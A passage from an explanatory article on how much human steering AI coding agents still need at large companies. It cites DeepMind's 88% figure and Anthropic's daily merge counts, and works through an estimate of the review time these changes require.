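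Even in a game, this approach would be dangerous for some parts. Restoring the old code doesn't bring back lost data, such as the mining game's saved worlds, or refund a player who was charged twice. Hourly releases therefore depend on keeping the irreversible parts separate and checking them more carefully.

### How much human steering remains

At large AI companies, agents write much of the code, but people still take part in most changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) cites an October figure from Google DeepMind showing that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it has automated.

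The 88% isn't a failure rate, because steering could include anything from approving a plan in ten seconds to rewriting half of the agent's work. People may also be involved because they have to decide what to build or because the company requires approval, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily remove either reason.

Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The number of changes is only a rough measure of useful work, since agents may split one job into many small changes. Anthropic also reports that when it built a new system for managing its code, skilled engineers still had to steer Claude away from overcomplicating parts of it in response to hypothetical problems.

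As agents produce more changes, the time a person spends on each one matters more. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a day and 88% of them need 15 minutes of someone's attention. That is 220 hours of work a day, or full-time work for about 28 people. If better agents cut this to three minutes per change, six people could do it, although 88% of the changes would still need a person.
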